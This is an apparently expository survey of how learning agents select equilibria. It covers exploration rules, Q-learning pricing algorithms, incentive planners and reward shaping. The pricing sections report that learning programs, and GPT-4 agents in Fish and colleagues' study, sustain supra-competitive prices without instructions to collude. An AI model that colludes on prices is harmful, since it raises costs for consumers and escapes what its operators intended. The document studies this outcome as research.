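Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, tie exploration to the payoff a player expects. Each player has a belief about the others' strategies and plays a nearly best response to it. After a long block of play, the player may test whether what it observed fits the belief. If the test fails, it draws a new belief at random. If the test succeeds, it usually keeps the belief but draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses.

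In the two-player stag hunt, suppose V is the payoff per round, f(V) = V and ξ = 0.1. Each player then explores after one successful test in 10,000 at stag, where V is 4, but after one in 1,000 at hare, where V is 3. A single exploration can break up either equilibrium, because the new strategy may contradict everyone else's beliefs and make them all start again. The number of players who must err therefore no longer matters, and hare loses the advantage that number gave it. Stag prevails because players explore more often at hare.

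With more players or unequal payoffs, the player with the lowest f(V) is the most likely to upset an equilibrium. Wang and Wu proved that the stochastically stable states are approximate equilibria in which this lowest value is as high as possible. A designer can therefore steer the group toward the outcome one player prefers by lowering that player's f, which makes the player more likely to upset an equilibrium. Suppose one equilibrium gives two players payoffs of 5 and 2, and another gives them 3 each. If f(V) = V for both players, the lowest values are 2 and 3, so the equal outcome lasts. If the designer changes f to V/5 for the first player only, the lowest values become 1 and 0.6, so the outcome that gives the first player 5 lasts instead.

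Wang and Wu also applied their theorem to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In the single-round equilibrium, firms produce more than would maximize their joint profit. If the game repeats and firms remember recent outputs, they can also sustain lower output by threatening to return temporarily to the single-round equilibrium whenever a firm produces a different amount. For example, if a firm earns 2 more per round from the lower output than from the single-round equilibrium, and cheating would gain it 5 once, three rounds of punishment are enough to deter it if it is patient.

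Competing as in a single round remains an equilibrium of the repeated game, but firms that earn less in that equilibrium explore more. Wang and Wu proved that if firms are patient, remember enough and observe each other accurately, suitable learning settings make every stochastically stable outcome collusive, even though no firm is trying to maximize joint profit. In these outcomes, the least profitable firm earns more than the lowest profit any firm makes in the single-round equilibrium. If the firms are identical, profits can come arbitrarily close to what a monopoly would earn. A longer memory never lowers the lowest expected profit, because firms can ignore the extra history.

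The theorem requires a good deal of coordination. Firms must know the structure of the game, change strategies only between shared blocks of play, and restart the game many times to collect data. Their tests must also be wrong far less often than the firms explore. In the stag hunt with ξ = 0.1, the tests could be wrong only about once in a billion times. The result shows that collusion can come from an exploration rule that looks harmless, but it doesn't show that pricing programs already in use explore this way.

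### Changing attitudes to risk

A designer who controls only some of the learners can change how those learners evaluate risk. Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026), in *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, calculate how many agents must be changed in this way. A risk-seeking agent gives extra weight to the chance of a high payoff, so it hunts stag even when few others do. In the running stag hunt example, an agent with a risk setting of 2, where 0 is neutral, switches to stag once 13.5% of the population hunts stag. It values a 13.5% chance of a payoff of 4 as much as a certain payoff of 3, which is a drastic change in attitude to risk.

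Let τ be the share of the population that must hunt stag before unmodified agents will, and let p be the share that the designer modifies. Once the modified agents all hunt stag, a further share τ − p of the population must err before the rest join them. Starting from all-stag, a share 1 − τ must err before the unmodified agents stop hunting stag. Stag prevails if τ − p < 1 − τ, that is, if p > 2τ − 1. In the running stag hunt example, τ is 3/4, so the designer must modify more than half of the agents. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, τ is 2/3, and a third is enough.

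The change in attitude must also be strong enough to bring the modified agents' threshold below the larger of 1 − τ and p/2. Modifying too few agents won't work even if they become extremely risk-seeking, and modifying nearly everyone slightly may have no effect.

An intervention that shifts only part of the population can do harm. With a risk setting of 2 in the running stag hunt, hare prevails if the designer modifies fewer than 27% of the agents, and stag prevails above 50%. In between, the modified agents hunt stag while the others hunt hare. At 40%, the modified agents earn 1.6 on average and the others earn 3, so the population averages 2.44, down from 3 before the intervention.

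When a group has three possible resting states, Young's method scores each one by the fewest errors needed to bring the group there from both of the others. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example with 100 agents, the smallest successful intervention modifies 34 of them. Moving from all-hare to the split state then takes 3 errors, and moving from there to all-stag takes 33, so all-stag has a score of 36. The split state has a score of 37, because reaching it takes 3 errors from all-hare and 34 from all-stag. All-hare has a score of 66. The state with the lowest score is stochastically stable, which here is all-stag, by a margin of one error.

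That margin decides the outcome only if errors are extremely rare, and then 33 errors may take almost forever to occur close together. Mohammadi and colleagues give no waiting times. A designer who modified 67 of the 100 agents would avoid this wait, because once those agents hunted stag, the rest would have reason to join them without any errors. In practice, the share of agents a designer needs to modify is therefore closer to τ than to 2τ − 1.

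### Q-learners that never stop exploring

The theorems above mostly concern learning rules designed for analysis. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied ordinary Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. These learners remember one round, and their learning and exploration rates stay constant. Simulations of pricing algorithms usually let exploration fade, but a learner that has to adapt to changing conditions must keep exploring. Because the Q-learners never settle permanently, Meylahn and Schäfer measured the share of time the learners spend on cooperative strategies.

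The most important cooperative equilibrium here is win-stay, lose-shift. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. If one player defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Constant exploration therefore interrupts cooperation without ending it. Under another equilibrium strategy, a player cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated, so a single accident leads to lasting defection. This second strategy was practically absent from the simulations.

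Meylahn and Schäfer compared cooperation with constant defection by looking at the gap between a learner's estimates for its two actions. They treated the equilibrium with the larger minimum gap as more stable, because random fluctuations can most easily reverse the order of the estimates in the situation where the gap is smallest. This comparison gives a formula for how much weight learners must put on future rewards before cooperation dominates.

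Suppose two players each get 8 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets nothing. With an exploration rate of 0.1, cooperation should dominate if a reward one round later is worth at least 54% as much as one now. Doubling the exploration rate raises this threshold to 71%, so an operator could shift these learners toward defection by making them explore more. In the milder prisoner's dilemma discussed earlier, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the formula predicts that cooperation will not dominate at any exploration rate.

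Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. It scored about 0.91 at predicting whether cooperative or uncooperative strategies would take up more of the time, where 1 is perfect and always making the same prediction scores at most 0.5. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether both players would defect most of the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether both would cooperate most of the time, partly because the players often made different choices when neither equilibrium dominated. The formula therefore predicts where constant defection stops dominating better than it predicts where full cooperation begins.

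Meylahn and Schäfer limited this test to learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1, because with slower learning or rarer exploration, runs from different starting values could still give different results after 200 million rounds. For such programs, the starting values may matter for longer than anyone would train them.

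## Starting values and fading exploration in pricing algorithms

Programs in simulated pricing markets usually explore less over time until they stop, and their behavior at that point tends to become permanent. Settings that nobody regards as strategic, such as the starting values or the number of available prices, can therefore determine whether the market ends up with competitive or high prices.

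### The standard market

Emilio Calvano and three other economists set the pattern for these experiments in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make, and each lets a Q-learning program set its price every period. The programs choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Each firm earns 0.223 if both charge the competitive price of 1.47, which is the equilibrium of a single round. Joint profit is highest at the monopoly price of 1.93, where each earns 0.338. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) describes this setup in detail.

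Each program chooses among 15 prices and tracks both prices from the previous period, so it can face 225 situations. It stores a value for each price in each situation, or 3,375 values. Each value estimates all future profit, counting each period's profit 95% as much as the one before. A steady profit is therefore worth 20 times its amount per period. In period t, the program picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), where β is a small number the researcher chooses. Otherwise it picks the price with the highest stored value.

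Calvano and colleagues measured the firms' profits on a scale from 0, the competitive profit, to 1, the monopoly profit. Average profits were between 0.7 and 0.9 across their settings, although the programs had no instructions to collude and observed only prices and their own profits. Learning took from about 400,000 periods to several million, which would be more than a thousand years for a firm that changed its price once a day.

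### How the programs stop testing alternatives

If β is 0.00001, a program still picks at random 37% of the time after 100,000 periods, 0.7% of the time after 500,000, and only once in 22,000 periods after a million. From then on it will make only four or five more random choices, however long the run continues. The two programs keep passing through the same few situations and update only the values they use there.

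The other values stay close to where they started. Calvano and colleagues set the starting value for each price to the long-run profit from charging it against a rival that picks prices at random. In their market, the highest starting value is about 6.3, for a price of 1.58. Early trials barely change this maximum because the rival is pricing almost at random then.

If both programs arrive at a price of 1.78, each earns 0.322 per period, and the stored value of staying there approaches 6.4. An alternative that still has its starting value looks worse, so the program tries it only by random choice. At the competitive price, staying is worth only 4.5, so a program there would soon turn to alternatives it had barely tested. Staying is worth the same as an alternative's starting value at a price of about 1.74. These starting values therefore make it easier to settle at a high price than at a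 competitive one.

A firm that cuts its price to 1.62 while the other stays at 1.78 raises its profit for that period from 0.322 to 0.354. But the program can't learn from a single trial what a well-planned series of price cuts would earn. It would also need good estimates for the situations that follow the first cut, which it has rarely encountered.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found this pattern in an audit of 1,024 pairs of pricing algorithms, each trained for 2 million periods. As exploration faded, the pairs came to visit only a small neighborhood of the path they were following. Elsewhere, the stored values were still the starting values or were based on a handful of trials. The average index, measured on prices rather than profits, was 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

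They then held each partner's behavior fixed and calculated the best reply to it. Switching to that reply would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average, and at least one program could have gained in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. So almost none of the pairs had reached an equilibrium. Their prices stayed high because the programs had stopped exploring, which is one way an outcome can appear to pass the removal test without being stable.

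If too little exploration is the cause, spreading it more thinly should change the result. With 200 prices instead of 15, a program faces 40,000 situations and stores 8 million values. A budget of 100,000 random choices comes to about 30 per value with 15 prices, but only one for every 80 values with 200. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the length of training and the range of prices fixed and refined the grid:

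| Number of prices | Average index |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.23 |

The differences between pairs also almost disappeared. The standard deviation of the index fell from 0.13 with 15 prices to below 0.003 with 100 or more.

An index of 0.23 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which is the price with the highest starting value in Calvano's market. The programs with the finest grids had probably learned very little and were still choosing prices near that one. So the experiment supports the view that coordinating on high prices takes repeated experience, but it doesn't show that sellers with many prices to choose from would learn to compete if they trained for longer.

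### Other settings that change the outcome

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove the conditions under which a price becomes permanent after exploration ends. The price must have the highest stored value in the situations that play passes through, and no alternative may have a stored value above the value of charging that price forever. The second condition is needed because each update moves the current price's stored value toward the value of charging it forever, which is 6.4 for a price of 1.78. An alternative with a stored value of 7 would eventually overtake it, but one at 6.3 never would.

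Chica and colleagues also show that high prices can lock in when every stored value starts at zero. Their proof considers a run in which all firms happen to choose the same high price in every period of exploration. The value of that price grows while the others stay at zero, so the firms never learn that undercutting is profitable. The proof gives a lower bound on the probability of lock-in, which is below 1 in 50,000 for two firms with 15 prices because it counts only this one run. The same proof applies to the competitive price, so chance choices during exploration can lock in either outcome.

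Random starting values can also decide the outcome if one price happens to start with a value far enough above the others. Chica and colleagues prove this only for cases where the learning rates used during exploration add up to less than 1/4. At the constant rate of 0.15 common in these experiments, the sum exceeds that limit by the second update. The result shows that starting values alone can produce high prices, but gives little indication of how often they do so in long training runs.

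Prices also depend on how the algorithm updates its values. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the value of the price it charged. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared this with a version that updates every price each period, using the profit each would have earned against the rival's actual price. In Calvano's market, a firm charging 1.78 with full updating would see that 1.62 would have earned more. A short-sighted program would switch, its rival would respond in the same way, and prices would fall. In the simpler market that Asker and colleagues studied, short-sighted programs' prices could stay close to the monopoly level with ordinary updating but became competitive with full updating. Full updating requires a firm to know what it would have sold at prices it did not charge, which is hard for a real seller to know.

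How fast programs revise their policies can favor either side, as Martucci and colleagues found in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a program's current values favor one action by 1, but its latest estimates favor another. If it adopts the new estimates fully, it switches however small the new advantage is. If it moves a tenth of the way toward them after each batch of experience, it switches after 3 batches when the new advantage is 4, but only after 11 when it is 0.5. When two players are about to switch in different directions, slow revision lets the one with more to gain switch first, which may remove the other's reason to switch.

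In most of these experiments, the researcher gives both programs the same settings, but competing firms would each choose their own. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats that choice as a game between the two designers. Each designer picks a learning rate, a constant exploration rate and a weight on future profit, with ten options for each. The researchers simulated all million combinations and found a single equilibrium, in which prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Some combinations produced much higher prices, but in those at least one designer would have earned more by changing its own settings. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strong collusion requires somebody to choose the settings jointly, which a platform could do if it supplied pricing software to competing sellers.

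### A regulator that takes part in the learning

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2020) study an electricity market in which a few operators each run a fleet of household batteries. Q-learning programs decide when each operator buys and sells power. Each program learns from past market prices and its own payoffs, without observing its rivals' actions. Batteries normally narrow the gap between low and high prices, but a large operator can profit by trading less to keep the gap wide. The programs quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin attribute to poor exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

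Abada and Lambin's *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an early conference summary, describes several remedies. They first added a player that aimed to maximize the welfare of the whole market or to reduce excess profits, but it had no significant effect on the other players. Zhang's Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets* (2023), found that adding such a player failed both in Abada and Lambin's model and in a simpler one, although suitable taxes or a scheme of rewards and penalties did raise welfare.

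Abada and Lambin had more success when a regulated body, such as the transmission grid operator, took an active part in the market to teach the programs to avoid collusive behavior while they were still learning. The summary describes the improvement as substantial but gives no figure. Outcomes were also more competitive when each small generator had its own independent algorithm than when a few operators controlled many batteries.

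Timing probably explains part of the regulator's success. A participant that acts during learning can expose the programs to alternatives they would otherwise leave untested. By the end of training, a brief intervention has much less effect. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program in a trained pair to cut its price for a single period, 98% of the pairs returned to their old prices, after 4.7 periods on average.

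Separating the partners is more disruptive. When programs that had stopped learning were paired with partners from other runs, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The high prices were therefore a convention within each pair, much like the private hint codes of the Hanabi players. In an earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, the programs kept learning after they were re-paired. Their profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. A regulator that broke up trained pairs might therefore lower prices only temporarily, since the new pairs could learn to keep them high again.

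### Punishment or poor exploration

The main dispute over these experiments is why the high prices last. Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for one period. Its rival cut its price too, and both returned to their old prices, typically within five to seven periods. Because the cut cost the first program more than it gained, the researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. In a later paper they called such collusion genuine, and called high prices spurious if the programs had merely failed to discover that undercutting pays. The distinction could matter in law, since the economist Joseph Harrington has argued that authorities should identify collusion by the strategies behind it rather than by high prices alone.

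Den Boer and colleagues studied a version with only two prices and showed that strategies without punishment can produce the same fall and recovery. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern with 15 prices and confirmed that a one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs. However, a forced price increase set off the same response as a cut. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, play returned to the same path from every possible situation, so its return after a price cut was not evidence of a special rule for cuts.

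These last two findings are weaker evidence against punishment than they appear. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) examined all 101 equilibria of a version with three prices. In one of them, both firms normally charge the middle price. If either firm raises or lowers its price, both charge the lowest price for one period and then return to the middle one. A genuine punishment strategy can therefore respond to price increases as well as cuts, and can lead back to the same price whatever prices the firms start from.

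Eschenbaum and Meylahn also looked for traces of punishment in 1,800 pairs of programs trained with Calvano's algorithm. In a collusive equilibrium, many routes back to the high price should pass through the same low-price situation. Pairs with more of these bottlenecks tended to have a higher profit index, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value for the three most informative measures. This is reasonable evidence that the programs' responses have some structure, but it does not establish that they make every kind of deviation unprofitable.

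The best-reply calculation tests this directly, and nearly all the pairs fail it. Most of the programs also undercut a rival that was certain to punish them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched them with a scripted rival that kept its price high until the program undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. Of 2,048 programs, 77% undercut it within four periods. Longer training may help somewhat. In five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, the average gain from the best reply was 10.4% instead of 17.5%, though five pairs are too few to be sure.

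Poor exploration therefore better explains the high prices in this market. The rival's response does make a single price cut unprofitable, but prices stay high because the programs never find the longer plans that would be profitable. This fits with *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024), which questions whether sophistication drives the high profits. According to den Boer and colleagues, an earlier version of that work found that more sophisticated algorithms moved toward competitive prices. But learners' cooperation isn't always a mistake, since Meylahn and Schäfer's Q-learners could sustain it while they kept exploring.

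### Sellers that follow written instructions

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer replaced the Q-learners with GPT-4, one of OpenAI's leading language models at the time, in a market much like Calvano's. Each period, the model received its instructions, the recent prices and profits, and notes it had written earlier, then chose a price.

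Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that told the model to pursue long-run profit without mentioning collusion. The first included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets, but clearly higher with the first.

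The model was the same in both cases, so the difference in prices came from the wording of its instructions, not from training. An operator can therefore undo the change by editing the instructions, without retraining the model. But the effect might not vanish at once, because the model would still see the earlier high prices and its own notes about them.

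## Temporary rewards and taxes

A temporary bonus can permanently change the outcome if it moves the learners into another basin of attraction before the operator withdraws it. In the running stag hunt example, if partners hunt stag 60% of the time, hunting stag yields 2.4 on average and hunting hare yields 3, so any bonus above 0.6 for hunting stag moves learners toward stag. As in the earlier example, the operator can withdraw the bonus once the share of stag hunting passes 75%.

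The smallest bonus that works is not the cheapest. For a population that starts at 60% and learns by exponential weights with a step size of 0.01, the approximate costs are:

| Bonus for hunting stag | Rounds until the share reaches 75% | Total paid per learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 447 | 174 |
| 0.7 | 217 | 99 |
| 1 | 104 | 69 |
| 2 | 41 | 55 |

With a bonus of 0.61, stag is barely better than hare at the start, so the share playing stag rises very slowly while the operator keeps giving the bonus. In practice, the operator should keep giving it until the share is a little above 75%, because at exactly that share the population could move toward either stag or hare by chance.

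### A planner that learns what to pay

This calculation requires an operator who knows the payoffs and the current share. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) instead built a program, the planning agent, that learns what rewards and penalties to give. It observes two learners as they repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect, and adds a reward or penalty of up to 3 points to each learner's payoff. It tries to maximize the learners' total payoff from the game, not counting these rewards and penalties.

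Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly for the planner, because its payments do not enter the total it is trying to raise. They affect that total only by changing what the learners do later. The planner therefore looks one learning step ahead, much as a player inside a game can do to shape an opponent. Let θᵢ be the number that sets learner i's probability of cooperating, Vᵢ its expected payoff from the game, Pᵢ its expected payment from the planner, and η the step size. The learner's next update is

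Δθᵢ = η × (slope of Vᵢ + Pᵢ in θᵢ).

If V is the learners' total payoff, its value after both updates is approximately

V + Σᵢ Δθᵢ × (slope of V in θᵢ).

The planner adjusts its payments to raise the players' total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma that Baumann and colleagues used, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Whatever the partner does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so the total rises by 2. The planner therefore learns to pay for cooperation, and any payment above 1 makes cooperation the better action.

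Baumann and colleagues compared this game with two others. In their version of the stag hunt, a lone defector gets 2 instead of 4. In Chicken, a lone defector gets 3.5 and a lone cooperator gets 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection pay 3 and 1 in all three games. The learners started out cooperating 25% of the time and played 4,000 rounds, after which the researchers switched the planner off and let them play 4,000 more. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs:

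| Game | Without a planner | With the planner | 4,000 rounds after switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |

The planner produced almost complete cooperation in every game, but cooperation lasted after the planner was removed only in the stag hunt. In that game, cooperating is the better choice once the partner cooperates more than half the time, so the planner only had to raise the cooperation rate from 25% to above 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always gains 1 by defecting, and the learners went back to defecting without the planner. The planner therefore has to stay on in that game, although its payments shrink as defection becomes rare.

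In Chicken, defecting is better against a partner who cooperates more than two thirds of the time, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. But once one player defects, the other does best to keep cooperating, because it gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The 53.8% has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. The learners' total payoff averaged 5.73, between the 6 they get when both cooperate and the 5.5 they get when only one does. Many pairs were probably still moving toward one-sided cooperation, so a longer test would lower the figure.

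The planner's success also depended on how it could change rewards and what it knew. When Baumann and colleagues let it only transfer rewards between the learners, mutual cooperation stayed at 98.9% in Chicken but fell to 69.2% in the stag hunt. The spread of the stag hunt results is consistent with seven successful runs and three complete failures. A transfer can compensate a lone cooperator by taking reward from the defector, which is most of what cooperation in Chicken requires, but it cannot reward both hunters at once.

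In these runs the planner had exact formulas for how payoffs depend on the learners' behavior. When it had to estimate this relationship from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma and 52.2% in Chicken. In the stag hunt, cooperation remained high, at 96.0%, but the average payment per round rose from 0.45 to 4.89. A planner can thus work from estimates if the target is an equilibrium, though it pays about ten times as much.

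### Larger environments

The same method produced cooperation among ten players in a prisoner's dilemma, but it has worked much less well in games where cooperating takes a sequence of moves. Baumann's master's thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), tested it in the Coin Game. Two agents, one red and one blue, move around a grid of nine squares and collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents collect coins regardless of color, they average zero points.

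In five runs of 250,000 episodes, the agents cooperated more than that baseline, but the amount varied widely and no run reached full cooperation. Learning took more than 100,000 episodes. In one run, an agent's reward ended well below zero. Baumann suggests that the planner may have been rewarding or penalizing agents for collecting coins of any color, which would let one agent collect more than the other without making either more cooperative.

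*Adaptive Mechanism Design in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Ji, Qin and Lei, 2023), an unpublished student project at ETH Zurich, reproduced the method in the prisoner's dilemma and reached 100% cooperation by estimating payoffs from 1,024 samples at a time. The original method disrupted training in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn 5 each if they are close together when one catches the prey, and a wolf that catches it alone earns 1. A modified version let the wolves learn to hunt, but they cooperated no more than wolves trained without a planner. The students also found no benefit in Gathering, a game in which agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam.

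This is only weak evidence that the method cannot work in such games, because the students had never trained reinforcement learners before and limited the planner to 0.05 points per step, which is small compared with a reward of 5. But this result and the Coin Game results give little reason to expect that a planner that succeeds with two actions will also succeed when it must evaluate whole sequences of actions.

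### Bonuses after people have failed to coordinate

Human groups can also keep a good outcome after the incentive that produced it is weakened. *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment with imaginary firms of four employees. The employees repeatedly chose how much effort to make, and the firm's success depended on the lowest effort any of them chose, as in the minimum-effort games of Van Huyck and colleagues. The bonus for coordinating was low at first, and groups typically settled on an inefficient outcome. Coordination improved when the experimenters raised the bonus. Once a group had reached a higher effort level, later cuts in the bonus had little effect.

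A higher bonus could help because employees then need less confidence that their colleagues will match their effort. Suppose an employee loses 5 points for each hour of effort, and everybody earns a bonus of 6 points for each hour that the least active employee works. An extra hour is then worthwhile only if the chance that all three colleagues also work it is above 5/6, or 83%. Raising the bonus to 8 points lowers this threshold to 62.5%, and raising it to 14 lowers it to 36%.

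Brandts and Cooper found that large increases had no more effect than small ones, though by this reasoning they should have worked better. Perhaps the increase mattered mainly as a signal. All four employees knew that the incentives had changed, so each had a reason to expect the others to try again. Independent learners would not react this way, because a change in the bonus affects them only through the rewards they receive.

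By contrast, effort collapsed in Van Huyck and colleagues' groups when the experimenters restored its cost. But those groups had 14 to 16 members, and a group of four is much less likely to include someone who loses confidence.

### Hysteresis from a change in exploration

A system shows hysteresis if an operator changes a setting and then restores it, but the learners do not return to where they were. The temporary bonuses above cause hysteresis in the stag hunt. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2018) shows that changing how much one player explores can also cause it, without bonuses.

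The players choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/T), where T is the temperature. A player with a temperature near zero almost always takes the action it rates best, while one with a very high temperature chooses almost at random. At positive temperatures, play settles where each player's probabilities follow this formula, given the payoffs that the other's probabilities produce. These resting points replace the game's exact equilibria, and changing the temperature can make some of them disappear.

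In one example, two players choose between actions A and B and earn nothing unless they match. If both choose A, player 1 earns 10 and player 2 earns 2. If both choose B, they earn 5 and 4. Player 1 has a temperature of 1 and player 2 has one of 2. They begin near B, where player 1 chooses A 5% of the time and player 2 does so 14% of the time.

The operator raises player 1's temperature. Player 1 then tries A more often, which makes A more attractive to player 2, and player 2's response makes A more attractive to player 1. Up to a temperature of about 1.51, play still settles at a resting point nearer to B, where player 1 chooses A at most 26% of the time. Above that temperature, this resting point no longer exists, and at the only remaining one player 1 chooses A about 98% of the time. When the operator restores the temperature to 1, the pair stays near A, with player 1 choosing it 99.7%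 of the time and player 2 choosing it 73% of the time.

The players' combined payoff rises from about 7.5 to 8.7, but player 2's payoff falls from 3.3 to 1.5, and both changes are permanent.

The change also relies on player 2 exploring. If player 2 always took its better action, it would choose B until player 1 chose A more than two thirds of the time. But while player 2 kept choosing B, raising player 1's temperature could not make player 1 choose A more than half the time. The pair would therefore return to B when the operator restored the setting.

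### A temporary tax on both technologies

*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) applies hysteresis to the problem of lock-in, where a population uses a wasteful technology although everyone would be better off with a cleaner one. Each technology gives its users a payoff equal to its share of the population, and the wasteful one also has a fixed cost. If that cost is 0.04, the wasteful technology gives the higher payoff as long as over 52% of people use it. A few people who switch early will therefore be worse off and switch back.

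A government could subsidize the clean technology, but when everybody uses the wasteful one, the subsidy would have to exceed 0.96 per user. Leonardos and colleagues propose a temporary tax on all earnings, at the same rate for both technologies. The tax narrows the gap between the two payoffs without changing which is higher. In the learning rule that Yang and colleagues use, halving every payoff has the same effect on where play settles as doubling the temperature: people try the lower-paying option more often.

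The tax works as follows:

1. As the government raises the tax, the effective temperature rises and the wasteful technology's share slowly falls to 69%.
2. At a temperature of about 0.42, this resting point merges with an unstable one and both disappear. Mathematicians call this a catastrophe. The share then drops to about 15%.
3. The government removes the tax. Since 15% is well below 52%, the clean technology now pays more, and the remaining users switch to it.

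Leonardos and colleagues prove that a temporary rise in temperature always produces this change in their model. They extend the proof to learning with limited disturbances and to technologies whose value grows faster with the number of users. The required temperature falls as the cost of the wasteful technology rises. At a cost of 0.2, a temperature of about 0.29 is enough.

However, the tax may have to be very high. A tax of 50% doubles the temperature and a tax of 75% quadruples it. If people's ordinary temperature is 0.1, reaching 0.42 requires a tax of about 76%, and if they do not explore at all, no tax below 100% has any effect. The intervention is brief, but it is not small relative to the game's payoffs. Leonardos and colleagues leave testing the idea on people to future work.

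The policy also depends on the clean technology being both risk dominant and payoff dominant. In the running stag hunt, where hare is risk dominant, the same tax could do lasting harm. If everyone begins by hunting stag, a tax that raises the temperature above about 0.28 moves nearly everyone to hare, and they stay there after it ends. No tax can bring them back, because even the strongest tax only makes hunters choose at random. Half of them would then hunt stag, but stag is the better choice only when at least 75% do, so an operator who wants stag has to reward stag hunting specifically.

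### Reward shaping that leaves the equilibria alone

A designer can also give learners extra rewards that cancel out, which removes the need to decide when to withdraw them. Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. In the potential-based form, which Andrew Ng and two colleagues introduced in 1999, the designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A learner that moves from situation s to situation s′ receives the extra reward

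F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the weight that the learner puts on a reward one step later.

Suppose hunters first walk to the forest, where the stag is, or to the field, where the hares are, and then hunt. The designer gives the forest a potential of 4 and everything else 0, and γ is 1. A hunter gains 4 points on entering the forest and loses 4 when the hunt ends. The extra rewards add up to zero over every complete hunt, so each strategy is worth as much as before. With γ below 1, the discounted extra rewards still add up to the same amount for every route from a given start to an end with zero potential.

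Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping rewards do not change the best policy of an agent that learns alone. Devlin and Kudenko's *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* extends the theory to several learners. It proves that the Nash equilibria stay the same, and that shaping a Q-learner's rewards is equivalent to changing its starting values.

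In the example, a shaped hunter behaves like an unshaped one whose estimate for hunting in the forest starts at 4 instead of 0. If both hunters are shaped, they soon meet in the forest, catch the stag and have no reason to change. If both start with estimates of 0, hunting hare has the advantage, because it always earns a reward and hunting stag alone does not. Shaping can therefore change which equilibrium the learners reach without adding or removing equilibria, just as starting values affected prices in the simulated markets.

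Devlin and Kudenko observe in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that potential-based shaping can improve the joint behavior that agents finally learn. It can also make that behavior worse, since a designer who gave the field the high potential would steer the hunters toward hare. It cannot make cooperation last in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because defection remains the only equilibrium. An ordinary bonus for entering the forest doesn't guarantee that the equilibria stay the same, because the learner keeps the 4 points and hunting stag appears to be worth more than it is.

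### Gifts between learners

The extra rewards can also come from the agents themselves. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let each agent give 10 points of its own reward to its partner as part of its action. In a one-round game, an agent therefore earns more by taking the same action without the gift. They prove that nobody gives at any equilibrium in which each player chooses a definite action, and that these equilibria otherwise match those of the original game. Gifts should therefore disappear as the agents learn, without anybody removing the option.

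The experiments used a stag hunt that pays 2 each for hunting together and 1 for foraging alone. An agent that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10 points, depending on the version, so hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts more than 75%, 87.5% or 92% of the time. The agents were deep Q-networks, which are Q-learners that store their estimates in a neural network. The table shows how many of 1,024 runs ended with everyone hunting:

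| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Lone hunter loses 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Lone hunter loses 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Lone hunter loses 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
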